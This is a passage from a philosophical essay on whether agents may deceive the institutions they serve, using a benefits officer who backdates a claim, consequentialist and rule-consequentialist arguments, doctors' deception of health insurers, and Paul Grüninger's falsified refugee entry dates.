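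The harm in trust that is no longer deserved is less clear. Sidgwick thought that only states of consciousness have value in themselves, so he would see no harm in a false belief that never affected anyone's experience. A utilitarian who values the satisfaction of preferences could disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer describe people who want their friends' honest opinions of their work but get flattery and never find out. On the preference view, these people's lives go worse, and so might the lives of managers who want true reports and unknowingly get false ones. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer now call themselves hedonistic utilitarians, so they can no longer use this argument.

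Undeserved trust can also have practical effects. By backdating the claim, the officer learns that a false date can get past the office's checks. Unlike an honest officer who noticed this weakness, he can't report it without drawing attention to his own file. If he says nothing, a colleague who takes bribes can use it too.

Finally, the lie may change the officer. Sidgwick warned that concealment usually harms "the agent's habits of veracity", and Bok similarly thought that undetected lies weaken a liar's scruples. The officer has found that backdating is easy and helps people, and nobody has told him he was wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had to assume an unusually self-disciplined surgeon to rule out this kind of change, and the officer has no particular reason to think he is as disciplined. Repetition also makes discovery more likely. If each false date has a 3% chance of discovery,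 the chance that managers will find at least one of ten is 26%, and they would probably then look for the others.

### Why confidence in secrecy is weak evidence

Even if the officer is practically certain that nobody will find out, he may be underestimating the risk, so he still has to count distrust and imitation, the harms that depend on discovery. He has to estimate the risk alone, since he can ask how many files the auditors sample but can't ask a colleague to look for flaws in his plan. He also wants the risk to be low because he wants to help the family. Much of the risk is outside his control, since the family might tell a neighbour how lucky they were. Eisenhower's story about the weather plane, for example, failed because the Soviet Union was holding the pilot.

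His certainty does not distinguish him from liars who are caught, many of whom presumably felt certain too. Suppose he puts the chance of discovery at 1%, but managers catch 7% of the officers who feel as sure as he does. If discovery would lead to a recheck of the whole office, his balance is −42 instead of +78. If the average loss from discovery is 202 units, the lower estimate, the same mistake makes his balance only about 12 units lower than he thinks.

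Other officers probably reason as he does. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 officers each backdate one claim a year, and that each correctly puts the chance of giving himself away at 1%. If these risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that managers will find at least one false date. They might then recheck everyone's files and find his, and the family could lose its home. He could fairly say that he did not cause the recheck and could not have prevented it by being honest. But his estimate of 1% was still too low, because it covered only his own mistakes.

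Sidgwick's requirement that the agent expect little imitation does not solve this problem, because the other 99 officers are not imitating anyone. They have never heard of the first officer's false entry, and each has reached the same conclusion from similar facts. Sidgwick was suspicious of exceptions that become customary within a profession. He thought people had usually relaxed the rule for their own convenience and not for the good of the community.

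## Judging the practice instead of the single act

A colleague who heard the benefits officer's reasoning might ask him what would happen if everyone did the same. She might be predicting that his false date will lead other officers to write their own. Or she might accept that nobody will copy him, and still think he should judge his act by what would follow if all 1,000 officers did it. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, called these the causal and hypothetical forms of the principle, a distinction he took from A. K. Stout. An act-consequentialist cares only about the causal form, because what would happen if everyone lied is not a consequence of one lie. The hypothetical form therefore needs some other defence.

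### Paley's forged bill

William Paley's *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) divides the bad consequences of an act into particular and general ones. The particular consequence is the harm that the single act directly causes. The general consequence is the violation of a useful general rule, which Paley estimated by asking what would happen if people in general were free to do the same sort of thing. For example, a forged bill costs the man who accepts it twenty or thirty pounds, but if everyone were free to forge bills, paper money would go out of use.

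Paley thought the general consequence usually matters more. He imagined an assassin who kills a rich tyrant so that a generous heir will inherit the estate. The killing might do more good than harm, but anyone who excuses this assassin must excuse everyone who kills a person they consider harmful. "You cannot permit one action and forbid another without showing a difference between them," Paley wrote. Similarly, he argued that people who think a secret act does no harm by example are proposing a general rule that secrecy justifies anything, and he thought no rule could be worse. He added that God would eventually reveal their secrets.

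Paley anticipated the objection that, if a thousand people committed such acts, it would be unjust to blame one of them for the harm done by all thousand. He replied that the reason for punishing an act is proportional to the whole harm that would follow from tolerating acts of that sort. This is sensible advice for a legislator, who decides for everybody at once, but the benefits officer decides about one file. If we blamed each of a thousand liars for the whole harm, we would count it a thousand times.

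C. D. Broad pointed out in *On the Function of False Hypotheses in Ethics* (1916) that the hypothesis that everyone will do the same is nearly always false, so it is hard to see why it should affect what anyone does. A. C. Ewing took up the same puzzle in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?* (1953), imagining a man in wartime who reasons that his enlisting won't shorten the war but will put him in danger and distress his family. Ewing thought that nearly everyone rejects this argument because the war would be lost if everybody accepted it, even though there was no reason to expect that everybody would.

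Ewing defended the common reaction from two premises that most consequentialists accept. The first is that if an act is right for one person, it is right for everyone whose circumstances are alike in all morally relevant ways. The second is that an act, or a class of acts, is wrong if it does more harm than good. Suppose a taxpayer keeps his money because he will miss it more than the state will. If everyone with that excuse stopped paying, the result would be disastrous, so it cannot be right for all of them, or for him. But his own payment makes no appreciable difference to the revenue, so the same theory also implies that he should keep the money. Ewing thought that consequentialists could avoid contradicting themselves only by counting unfairness as an evil in its own right.

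They might answer that the taxpayer's circumstances include the fact that most other people pay. Evasion would then be right only while it was rare. Ewing replied that even if evasion were common, one person's payment would still make no appreciable difference. Whether he was right depends on how the harm grows, and for lies there is reason to think he was wrong.

The officer first needs to know which class of acts to ask about. His entry is a lie, a false date, and a false date that keeps a family in its home, and the consequences would be quite different if everyone did each of these. Ewing's rule was to choose the largest class whose members share all the features that seriously matter morally. Kant thought that a principle of lying whenever it suits us becomes inconsistent if everybody follows it, and concluded that one may not lie even to a would-be murderer about where his victim is.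 Ewing used his rule to object that the right class is lies told to murderers to save their victims, and that it is far from clear we would be worse off if murderers could not believe what people told them.

The officer can use the same rule to exclude false dates written for friends or for bribes from the class. He can't narrow the class to his own act, because his name and the colour of the envelope are morally irrelevant. If each of the 1,000 officers receives one claim a year from a family that is a day late and will lose its home, 999 of his colleagues have an excuse as good as his.

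### Harm that grows faster than the number of lies

In *Utilitarianism revised* (1936), Harrod argued that some acts, including lies, have more than *n* times the consequences of a single act when people perform them *n* times. Each liar who assessed his lie as if it were the only one could therefore find that it did good overall, even though the lies together did more harm than good.

To see how this works in the benefits office, set aside the earlier estimates of discovery and suppose that *n* false dates a year do

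0.2 × *n*²

units of harm to trust. The square is an assumption, but a harm of roughly this shape is plausible. As false dates become more common, managers come across more of them and also take each one more seriously, and if both effects grow in proportion to *n*, the harm grows with its square. The surveillance court's distrust of the FBI widened in a similar way as the court learned of more errors.

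Each false date has an immediate balance of +98, so the value of the whole practice is

98*n* − 0.2*n*².

| Officers who backdate a claim | Immediate good | Harm to trust | Balance | Harm added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0.2 | +97.8 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 1,078 | 24.2 | +1,053.8 | 4.2 |
| 245 | 24,010 | 12,005 | +12,005 | 97.8 |
| 401 | 39,298 | 32,160.2 | +7,137.8 | 160.2 |
| 490 | 48,020 | 48,020 | 0 | 195.8 |
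| 1,000 | 98,000 | 200,000 | −102,000 | 399.8 |

If all 1,000 officers backdate a claim, they do 98,000 units of good and 200,000 of harm. Multiplying the harm measured from one lie by 1,000 would have predicted only 200 units. The net benefit is greatest at about 245 lies, after which each further lie does more harm than good.

An act-consequentialist can reach this conclusion without the hypothetical question. When 400 officers have already backdated claims, the next officer who backdates one does 98 units of good by saving a family and 160.2 units of harm, so his act is wrong because of its own consequences. Ewing allowed for this by restricting his test to cases where one person's contribution is too small to outweigh the hardship of making it, since otherwise "the action is already justified by its own effects". But his claim that one more evasion never matters is false here, because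 the harm each lie adds depends on how many others there are.

But the curve can't keep rising forever. An office can lose only as much as its reliance on its officers is worth, and once its managers believe no dates at all, another false one does no further harm. Suppose this happens when the harm reaches 100,000 units, at about 707 false dates. If all 1,000 officers backdate a claim, the balance is

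98,000 − 100,000 = −2,000.

Each officer can truthfully say that, given what the other 999 are doing, his lie saves a home and does no harm. No officer can improve matters by stopping alone, yet they would all do better if none of them lied, and much better if only 245 did. This is the same problem as Ewing's taxpayer, but it arises only when lying is very common.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, separates two questions. One is whether the best result for a group is compatible with every member acting as act-consequentialism requires. The other is whether their doing so guarantees that result. In the benefits office the best result is compatible with the theory, because when exactly 245 officers lie, each of them does slightly more good than harm, and each of the other 755 would do slightly more harm than good by joining them. But the theory doesn't guarantee that result,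 because once trust has collapsed, all 1,000 officers also satisfy it by lying. David Lyons, in *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism*, gives a milder example, in which Alice and Barbara sound best when Alice sings high and Barbara low. If Barbara is already singing high, Alice does best to sing low. Each is then doing the best she can given what the other is doing, though they would sound better if they switched.

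### Who may be among the 245

The sum determines how many officers may lie, but not which ones. All 1,000 have the same excuse, so by Ewing's first premise, what is right for one should be right for all.

The officers could go in order, giving a false date to only the first 245 late claims of the year. But no officer knows his place in that order, because his colleagues hide their false dates. If he thinks it equally likely that 10 or 500 colleagues have already done it, his own lie will do either 4.2 or 200.2 units of harm, an average of 102.2. This leaves a balance of −4.2, so he should refuse the claim even though there is an even chance that his lie would do almost no harm.

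Smart considered a similar case, in which an edict forbids people to water their gardens during a drought. He thought nobody in a society of act-consequentialists would water secretly, because whatever is rational for one of them is rational for the others, and it would be disastrous if they all did it. This conclusion is too strong, since each of them could decide by chance whether to water. If every benefits officer followed the same rule, privately drawing a lot that gave him a 24.5% chance of backdating his claim, the number of false dates would usually fall between about 220 and 270. The average balance would be about +11,968, only 37 units below the best possible.

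Few people would be happy with this way of deciding who keeps a home. Two families in the same trouble would fare differently because chance gave them different officers, and they would neither know this nor be able to challenge it. Ewing describes the unfairness of people escaping a burden that others carry. The officer who deceives escapes no burden, but his choice is unfair in another way to a family whose officer was honest.

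Choosing by need would be better. If only the neediest quarter of the families got false dates, there would be 250 a year, almost exactly the best number. But each officer sees only about 100 files a year and has met only his own late family. If the 250 officers with the neediest families all judged correctly, and a third of the other 750 wrongly believed that their family belonged in that group, there would be 500 false dates. The balance would be −1,000, even counting every family's benefit at the full 98 units.

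The officers could avoid these mistakes by meeting to compare cases. Regan recommends something similar in his "co-operative utilitarianism", where each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. He found the idea in a neglected passage of Harrod's article, where Harrod asks whether a practice is still worth following if only conscientious people follow it. In the benefits office, the answer depends on how many officers will backdate claims whatever anyone thinks. If 100 will, the other 900 should choose 145 among themselves to do the same. If 300 will, the next false date would do 120.2 units of harm, and all the conscientious officers should be honest.

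Regan's procedure works well for people who can talk to each other openly. Officers who used it to plan 245 false dates would be running a conspiracy of several hundred people, which managers would probably discover. If the officers could discuss the plan with the managers, they would not need false dates, because the managers could set aside 245 open exceptions for hardship.

### Could act-consequentialists believe one another?

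So far the officers' managers have known nothing about how their officers reason. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson asked what would happen if everybody in a society were a perfectly rational act-consequentialist and everybody knew it. He concluded that they could not rely on each other's word at all, so people who applied the theory correctly would have worse lives than people who had never heard of it.

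Adrian Piper explains why in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*. A speaker in this society will tell the truth only if that has the best results. Telling the truth usually has good results because the hearer expects it and acts on it. But she will expect it only if she has reason to think the speaker will be truthful. The speaker knows this, so he can't decide until he knows what she expects, and she can't expect anything until she knows what he will decide. The same problem arises with promises and every other act whose value depends on someone expecting it.

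David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) that Hodgson had assumed, without saying so, that his people know nothing except what the example says about them. Lewis imagined two act-consequentialists in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The outcome will be good if they press the same colour and bad if they don't. One of them sends a message that he has pressed red. On Hodgson's reasoning the other should ignore it, which seems absurd. If she expects him to be truthful, she will press red, and if he expects her to do that, he has good reason to be truthful. Their theory allows them to have these expectations, and people who have spoken a common language all their lives do have them.

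Piper thinks this reply, and a similar one by Allan Gibbard, begs the question. She argues that a history of truthfulness gives people a reason to expect more of it, but that such a history could not have begun among people guided only by the principle of utility. She may be right about an imaginary society with no past, but the managers at the benefits office have read accurate dates for years. Peped's *Summary*, a student guide to an article by Peter Singer on this debate, also notes that an argument of this kind would not obviously prove act-consequentialism false, because the theory might be true even if people would do better not to live by it.

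Lewis's example is also easier than the officer's case because his two people want the same outcome, while the managers want to refuse late claims and the officer wants to pay this one. If the managers knew that all their officers were act-consequentialists, they would still believe most of the dates, since an officer has no reason to falsify the date on a claim that arrived a month early, but they would have good reason to doubt the dates nearest the deadline. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive on the last day and officers backdate 245 late ones to that day. More than 99.7% of the office's 100,000 dates are true, but about a fifth of the last-day dates are false.

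Managers who understood this would recheck those 1,245 files and find nearly all the false dates. At the earlier rate of 0.02 units a file, this would use only about 25 units. Hodgson was therefore probably wrong to think that known act-consequentialists could tell each other nothing. They would, however, lose the ability to deceive each other for a good cause, and so lose the 12,005 units of good that the best pattern of lies seemed to offer. The officers can have that benefit only while their managers believe the officers follow a stricter rule than they actually do.

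If the officers' exceptions were instead known and accepted, they would become part of the rule. Piper's *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* describes this in Sidgwick's community of enlightened utilitarians, where a justified departure from a rule adds a qualifying clause to it. The question is then which clauses the rule should have.

### Hooker's rules

Samuel Johnson defended truthfulness as necessary to "the comfort of life", which depends on people being able to trust each other. MacIntyre (1994) pointed out that someone who values the rule against lying only as a means to this end has to consider whether a few well-defined exceptions would serve the end better, and rule-consequentialists take up that question.

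Hooker gives the most careful version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that it would be best for the overwhelming majority of each new generation to accept. He takes 90% as a working figure, since any real society includes people who don't accept its morality. Accepting a rule means more than obeying it. Someone who accepts a rule against lying wants not to lie, feels guilty after lying, and thinks badly of others who lie. The value of a set of rules therefore depends partly on how hard it is to teach to children, as well as on how it affects people's confidence in each other.

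These burdens favour simple rules. A long list of exceptions is harder to learn, and it gives people more chances to misapply it or persuade themselves that it covers their own case. Listeners also have to wonder whether the speaker thinks he has found an exception. Hooker applies his test to the morality of a whole society, but the benefits office example can illustrate the choice.

Suppose first that the office teaches its officers never to falsify a date. If 900 of them accept this and the other 100 backdate their late claims anyway, the balance is 9,800 − 2,000 = +7,800. Now suppose it teaches a list of exceptions that would cover 245 of the 1,000 families. About 220 of the 900 officers who accept the list would be handling a family it covers, so with the 100 who accept no rule there would be 320 false dates and a balance of +10,880. If 70 of the remaining 680 officers wrongly decide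 that the list covers their family, there will be 390 false dates and the balance falls to +7,800, the same as for the ban. The list is worth having only if about 90% of these officers judge correctly. If teaching the list also lowers the balance by 2 more units per officer, 30 mistakes, a rate of 4.4%, are enough to cancel its advantage.

All the good the ban appears to do here comes from the tenth of the officers who break it, so its balance would be zero if everybody accepted it. If everybody accepted the list and judged perfectly, its balance would be +12,005, less the burden of teaching it. Even ignoring that burden, about a third of the officers outside the list would have to misjudge before the ban did better. The comparison therefore depends heavily on assuming 90% acceptance. Michael Ridge objected in *Introducing Variable-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2006) to choosing any one level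 of acceptance, and proposed comparing rules by their average results across all levels. That is less arbitrary, though it gives weight to levels of acceptance that may never occur.

Hooker includes one broad exception, for preventing disasters. Without it, a rule against lying would require us to tell a murderer where his victim is. The exception is easy to teach, because nearly everyone already believes it, and people rarely face disasters. It also doesn't harm trust much, since few of us would feel less secure knowing that others would lie to save a life.

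Losing a home is terrible for a family, but if the officer counts it as a disaster for one family, he must count it for the other 999 too. An exception covering all of them would produce the balance of −102,000 at the bottom of the first table. A disaster exception works only if it applies rarely. Suppose in five cases a year somebody will probably die unless the office pays. Five false dates would do 5 units of harm to trust, and a rule that allowed them would clearly be better than one that did not. Hooker admits that the word "disaster" is vague, and his theory will give no definite answer in some cases between these two. He thinks the threshold is higher for breaking more important rules, which gives an officer some guidance but doesn't tell him exactly where the threshold is.

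### Does the theory collapse?

The best-known objection to rule-consequentialism is that it is act-consequentialism in disguise. Lyons developed it at length in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Suppose a rule forbids some act that would have the best results. The rule would do more good with an exception for exactly that sort of case. We can go on adding exceptions until the rule forbids nothing that an act-consequentialist would do. Smart had argued more briefly in 1956 that if "act for the best" is itself one of the rules, it will conflict with any other rule whenever obeying that rule is not for the best, and will prevail each time.

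Hooker replies that the argument works only if we judge rules by what happens when people obey them perfectly. If we judge them by what happens when people accept them, each added exception has drawbacks, as it did for the list in the benefits office. A society that taught the single rule "do whatever has the best results" would have to train people to overcome their bias towards themselves and their families, and would still see many mistakes and much suspicion. If another set of rules would have better results once we count these drawbacks, rule-consequentialism requires us to follow that set, and the two theories differ about what to do.

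The reply seems to succeed. In the benefits office, the rule that matches act-consequentialism is roughly "backdate the claim if fewer than 245 others have done so". No officer could follow it without knowing how many others have backdated claims, which his colleagues are hiding. But the reply exposes the rule-consequentialist to Smart's other charge, because he must now admit that his rules sometimes forbid the act with the best results.

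### Rule worship

Smart compared moral rules to a nautical almanac that gives a ship's position correctly in 99% of cases. A sailor who lacks time for a long calculation, or who often makes mistakes, should use the almanac. But a sailor who has done the calculation and is sure it is right would be foolish to follow the almanac when the two disagree. Smart thought that someone who keeps a moral rule when he knows that breaking it would prevent avoidable misery is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship".

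The charge against the ban is strongest in the case of the first officer to backdate a claim. If he knows that nobody else is doing it, the lie does 0.2 units of harm to trust and saves a family's home, yet the ban forbids it. Act-consequentialism also forbids the 401st officer to lie, but it permits the lie for officers who are among the first 245 and have good reason to think so, and for officers acting after trust has collapsed, when another false date does no further harm. Smart would say that an officer who knows he is in either position should disregard the ban, as a sailor would disregard an almanac he knows to be wrong.

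Hooker replies partly by pointing to the disaster exception, which limits how much misery a rule can require anyone to allow. He also denies that rule-consequentialists must start from a commitment to doing as much good as possible. If they did, they would be inconsistent to obey a rule when breaking it would do more good. He defends the theory because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, and explains them by a single impartial principle. For example, most of us think it is wrong to break a promise merely because breaking it would do slightly more good, and rule-consequentialism both fits and explains that conviction.

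This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it won't persuade Smart, who thought that common moral convictions were partly superstitious and partly confused. The dispute therefore depends on how far we should trust convictions about particular cases. Even if we trust them, they may not support Hooker in the first officer's case. Most people who heard his story would probably want the family to keep its home, and 98 units against 0.2 is much more than a slight gain.

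Act-consequentialists can also keep much of the appeal of rules. Smart thought they should praise someone for rescuing a drowning man who turned out to be Hitler, because the habit of rescuing people is so valuable, even though this rescue did harm. They could likewise praise an honest officer who refused a claim when backdating it would have been better. Lyons goes further and suggests that firm honesty may do more good in the long run than deciding each case on its merits, since it makes co-operation easier. He presents this only as a possibility, which depends partly on whether people could acquire the same character by always doing what is best. If he is right, an office might do well to hire people who would never consider a false date, and to accept that they will sometimes refuse a family they should have helped.

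Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, offers the officer a reason, independent of rules and of convictions about cases, to think about the practice. Act-consequentialists treat what other people will do as a fact to react to. But many of those people are also trying to do what they should, so their reasoning helps determine those facts. Hayward argues that moral agents could reach better outcomes than strict act-consequentialists if they understood their options collectively. In the collapsed office, each of the 1,000 officers correctly takes the other 999 lies as given, and the result stays at −2,000 because all of them do. If they asked what they should do together, they could reach a better pattern.

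It is a good argument for teaching officers to reason that way, but it is less decisive for one officer whose colleagues do not, because changing his own reasoning will not change theirs. Lyons mentions a standard example of the same problem for rule-consequentialism, in which resistance to an oppressive regime succeeds only if many people join it, and one person who resists alone may make things worse than if nobody had. Honesty can be like this too. In an office where managers stopped believing the dates long ago, an officer who records a late claim truthfully causes a family to lose its home and protects no trust, because none is left. Hooker's 90% was meant to allow for a few people who reject the rules, and it gives little guidance to somebody who is almost alone in keeping them.

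## Whether the institution deserves to be able to rely on its agents

In the sums so far, we have treated the managers' trust in their officers as worth protecting, which is reasonable for an office that pays housing support. But an office could keep equally accurate files to evict families because of their religion. Its managers would also save time by believing what their officers write, and they would use that time to evict more families.

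An institution's ability to rely on its agents is valuable only as a means, because it lets the institution do more of whatever it already does. Langston (2023), in *How to Exercise Integrity in Medical Billing*, makes a similar point about people. He thinks virtues such as courage, self-control and integrity amplify a person's other virtues and vices. A thief with more self-control, for example, is probably more successful.

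Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year when it trusts its officers, but would decide only 90,000 if it stopped trusting them and checked every date. Whether losing those 10,000 decisions is bad depends on the effects of an average decision.

| Value of an average decision | Effect of losing reliance |
|---|---|
| +0.2 | −2,000 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | +2,000 |

The loss of 2,000 units equals the earlier estimate for rechecking the whole benefits office. If the average decision does harm, a false date that managers discovered would do some good, provided that they responded by deciding fewer cases. They might instead find a cruder method that depends less on their officers.

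### How doctors game health insurers

Health insurers do both good and harm. They pay for treatment out of limited money that many people contribute, so they need rules about what to pay for. Some of those rules deny patients treatment that their doctors think they need. Doctors sometimes get around the rules by misdescribing the patient, which medical ethicists call "gaming the system".

*Why Physicians Ought to Lie for Their Patients* (Tavaglione and Hurst, 2012) defends doctors who deceive insurers to help their patients. Tavaglione's earlier draft of the same title divides the practice into four grades. In the mildest, a doctor chooses the most favourable of several correct descriptions, for instance by listing the most serious of a patient's problems. In the second, the doctor exaggerates, for instance by ordering a routine screening test to "rule out cancer". In the third, the doctor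 changes the diagnosis, for instance by telling the insurer that a skin condition is new when the patient had it before her policy began. In the most serious, the doctor invents symptoms, for instance by reporting a suspicious breast lump so that the insurer will pay for a mammogram for a woman of 55 with a family history of breast cancer. Choosing a favourable but correct description need not deceive anyone, but changing a diagnosis and inventing a symptom are lies.

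*Lying for patients* (Freeman, Rathore and colleagues, 1999) reports a postal survey of American specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor read six cases in which a colleague was considering deceiving an insurer, and said whether the colleague should do it (Apgar, 2000, *Is Lying to Insurance Companies Acceptable?*).

| Treatment at stake | Doctors who approved of deception |
|---|---|
| Coronary bypass surgery | 57.7% |
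| Surgery to restore blood flow in blocked arteries | 56.2% |
| Intravenous pain medication and nutrition | 47.5% |
| Screening mammography | 34.8% |
| Emergency psychiatric referral | 32.1% |
| Cosmetic nose surgery | 2.5% |

More than a quarter of the doctors approved in none of the cases, and 13.6% approved in all of them except the nose surgery. Freeman and colleagues selected 602 doctors but used only 169 responses, so the percentages are rough.

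*Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia and colleagues, 2000) reports a 1998 survey of a random national sample of 1,124 doctors, of whom 720 replied. 39% said that in the previous year they had at least "sometimes" exaggerated a patient's condition, changed a billing diagnosis or reported a symptom that the patient did not have. The American Academy of Family Physicians gives the figure for invented symptoms as 10%. Doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were no less likely to use these tactics, but those who felt short of time or whose patients had asked them to deceive an insurer were more likely to.

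Petersen's *Health Fraud or "Covert Advocacy?"* reports that 28.5% of the doctors in Wynia's survey thought gaming the system was necessary for good care, but only 15.3% thought it was ethical. Many who gamed it were therefore doing something they would not have defended as ethical.

Younger doctors gave similar answers. Everett, Walters and colleagues, in *To lie or not to lie*, analysed forum posts that doctors in training at Loma Linda University in California wrote for compulsory online courses between 2002 and 2007. Of these doctors, 47.3% said they would deceive an insurer to get more for a patient. Only 4.2% of those willing to lie gave self-serving reasons, though people writing for a compulsory ethics discussion have an obvious motive to give nobler ones.

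These surveys show that insurers could not safely assume doctors' reports were true, and that the doctors mostly believed they were helping their patients. None of the surveys measured how many claims were false or how much those claims cost.

### Morreim's case against gaming

E. Haavi Morreim argued against the practice in *Gaming the System* (1991). According to Tavaglione, she thought that gaming breaks legitimate agreements between patients and insurers, and called it an "invitation to economic anarchy". She also thought it unfair to other patients. No health system can give everyone everything they need, so people who take more than their share are freeloading, even if they do it for their health. She also warned that gaming can keep unwise rules in force, because doctors get around them instead of challenging them.

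Tavaglione lists further harms that critics of gaming have raised. A false diagnosis stays in the patient's medical record and can mislead the next doctor. It also distorts health statistics, much as backdating distorts the benefits office's figures. Patients who know doctors socially may get more help than others, and a needier patient may lose a hospital bed to one whose doctor lied.

Only some of these objections depend on how well the insurer behaves. If it divides its money unfairly, it is hard to accuse a patient of taking more than a fair share. But a false diagnosis can mislead the next doctor no matter how badly the insurer behaves.

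### The "idealistic fallacy"

Tavaglione and Hurst argue that gaming the system can be a duty. They start from the idea that medicine has its own morality, which comes from its purpose of helping people who face disease or injury. If an insurer won't pay for a treatment a patient needs, a doctor who takes that purpose seriously has to find a way round the insurer.

They think most objections to this commit the "idealistic fallacy" of judging people in an unjust world by standards that suit a just one. Tavaglione takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Phillips, who argued that following ideal principles in a bad situation can defeat the ideal itself. In one of Phillips's examples, a professor devoted to truthfulness lies to a McCarthyist committee about what goes on at his university so that people can still speak some truths in the classroom.

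Tavaglione applies this to Morreim's objections. He argues that a duty to respect the distribution of health care assumes that the distribution is just. The duty to keep agreements has little force against doctors, because in many private systems the patient signs the contract with the insurer and the doctor has promised the insurer nothing. On lost trust, he writes that "trust per se is not necessarily a good thing", since people can trust a scoundrel. He does not think that reducing trust in an unjust health system is a fatal objection to gaming it, and organised gaming might even push the system's managers to reform it.

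He is right about trust, but he concludes too quickly from the imperfection of real health systems that they do not deserve to be believed. He accepts that even a perfectly just system would refuse some treatments, so a refusal alone does not show that the insurer is unjust. The system's imperfection does not show that this particular refusal is unjust either. If imperfection were enough, the same argument would allow people to deceive almost any authority, since all are imperfect.

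The appeal to medicine's own purpose has a similar weakness, because other professions have purposes too. An insurer's reviewer is supposed to protect money that other patients will need, and Oliver North could have said that an intelligence officer's purpose is to protect his agents. Tavaglione adds that the duty to help patients counts double for doctors, because it belongs both to medicine and to ordinary morality. But counting the duty twice doesn't increase the benefit that the woman in his example gets from her mammogram.

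To reduce the harms to other people, he proposes that doctors game the system together. They could agree on a code that misleads insurers but not other doctors, give up a bed when a colleague has a needier patient, and keep secret statistics for future reformers. If every doctor gamed whenever a patient needed it, well-connected patients would have no advantage. The plan would reduce some of the harm, but a secret code that most doctors know is unlikely to stay secret. Doctors would also be dividing up an insurer's money by rules that the people who paid it in had never seen.

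### Who pays when insurers stop believing doctors

*The American Journal of Bioethics* published several replies, which Zuger (2013) summarised in *The Lies We Tell in the Exam Room* for The New York Times. Some ethicists warned that insurers would become stricter if too many doctors deceived them to help patients. Thomas Huddle thought that all lies, even those told for a good cause, endanger the moral fabric of medicine. Robert Sade, like Bok, worried that each lie makes the liar readier to tell another.

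The answers of doctors in training at Loma Linda are some evidence against Sade. Nearly half said they would deceive an insurer, but 90.3% said they would tell patients the truth about medical errors, so willingness to lie to insurers does not seem to go with a general willingness to lie. However, they were only describing what they would do, and most had not yet had long careers in which a habit of lying could form.

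Of the three warnings, the one about stricter insurers matters most to whether insurers deserve to rely on doctors. An insurer that stops believing reports of breast lumps can demand a second opinion or a biopsy result before it pays. Women whose lumps are real then have to wait, including patients of doctors who have never lied. Wynia and colleagues expected doctors to respond to tighter restrictions with more gaming, which would give insurers a reason to tighten them again. Someone who thinks insurers deserve no consideration should still count this harm, because patients bear it.

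The public seems fairly relaxed about gaming. Wynia told American Medical News (2005) that people were "unperturbed" by his survey, and that many were glad to have someone on their side. UChicago Medicine's *Study shows public support for doctors who deceive insurers* (2003) reports that 26% of the prospective jurors questioned thought a doctor should mislead an insurer to get treatment paid for. Patients might therefore keep trusting doctors whose lies came to light. But the insurer's staff, who read the doctors' reports, would not keep believing them just because patients approved of the lies.

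When an insurer mostly spends its money on people who need treatment, being less able to rely on its agents is therefore a real harm. That harm may count for less where refusing coverage defeats the purpose of the insurance. Langston discusses Joseph Heath's term "honest fraud", which refers to claims that break the letter of the rules but keep to their spirit. If the insurer meant to cover mammograms for women at high risk and its rules left out family history by mistake, the invented lump gets the patient something close to what the insurer intended, though it also puts a false finding in her medical record.

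### Paul Grüninger's entry dates

In 1938 Paul Grüninger commanded the police of St Gallen, a Swiss canton on the Austrian border. Germany had annexed Austria that March, and Jews were trying to escape. Heinrich Rothmund, who ran the federal police for foreigners, called the cantonal police chiefs to a conference in Bern on 17 August. Fuchs, in *Menschlichkeit an der Grenze*, quotes Grüninger telling them that they could not humanely send the refugees back, and that people they turned away would enter secretly anyway. He did not persuade Rothmund. Two days later the government closed the border and required officials to return anyone who crossed it illegally.

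Grüninger kept letting refugees in. He had the entry dates on some of their papers changed to before the closure. In the Jewish refugee aid organisation's files, these papers replaced those of refugees who had already left the country, to keep the total the same. He also falsely certified that some refugees lived in St Gallen. *Paul Grüninger*, by Israel's Holocaust memorial Yad Vashem, adds that he falsely reported how many refugees had arrived and hindered attempts to trace people who had entered illegally. The court that tried him treated 21 cases of backdating as proven. Fuchs credits him with saving more than 2,000 people, and the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Finally Clear Rescuer of WWII Jews* (1995) gives a figure of up to 3,000.

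By December 1938 officials in Bern had heard how loosely St Gallen was applying the rules, and Rothmund demanded exact figures from Valentin Keel, the cantonal minister in charge of the police. Keel had supported Grüninger until then, but he faced an election in March 1939 and agreed to an investigation. The canton suspended Grüninger on 31 March and dismissed him on 12 May, according to Staatsarchiv St.Gallen's *Paul Grüninger (1891-1972)*. On 23 December 1940 a district court convicted him of breach of duty and falsifying documents. It fined him 300 francs and made him pay about 1,000 francs in costs. Yad Vashem reports that the court recognised his altruistic motives but held that a state employee had to follow his instructions.

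He lost his pension, lived on odd jobs and occasional teaching, and died poor in 1972. The cantonal government rehabilitated him in 1993. In 1995, five judges annulled his conviction in the courthouse where he had been tried.

### What his falsifications cost the state

Grüninger damaged the state's ability to rely on its officers. Federal officials in Bern could not tell from St Gallen's figures how many refugees were crossing the border. During the 1939 investigation, refugees had to fill in questionnaires so that officials could record their entries into Switzerland again, much as the benefits office might have to recheck its files.

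But Bern wanted accurate figures so that it could enforce the closure. The more it could rely on St Gallen's reports, the more refugees it could send back. So nobody should have weighed the loss of accurate figures against the refugees' lives, and if that loss made the closure harder to enforce, it was a gain. This judgment doesn't depend on hindsight. Fuchs writes that Grüninger and others already knew what return meant, because border guards heard about it from the refugees and newspapers had described the concentration camps.

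The precedent also becomes a benefit here, since more refugees would have lived if other police commanders had copied Grüninger. Some of his subordinates and colleagues at the border were already taking similar risks. In November 1938 a border guard, Alfons Eigenmann, stopped a couple and their small son, whom guards had turned back several times. He took the family into his house and appealed to Grüninger, who made sure they could stay.

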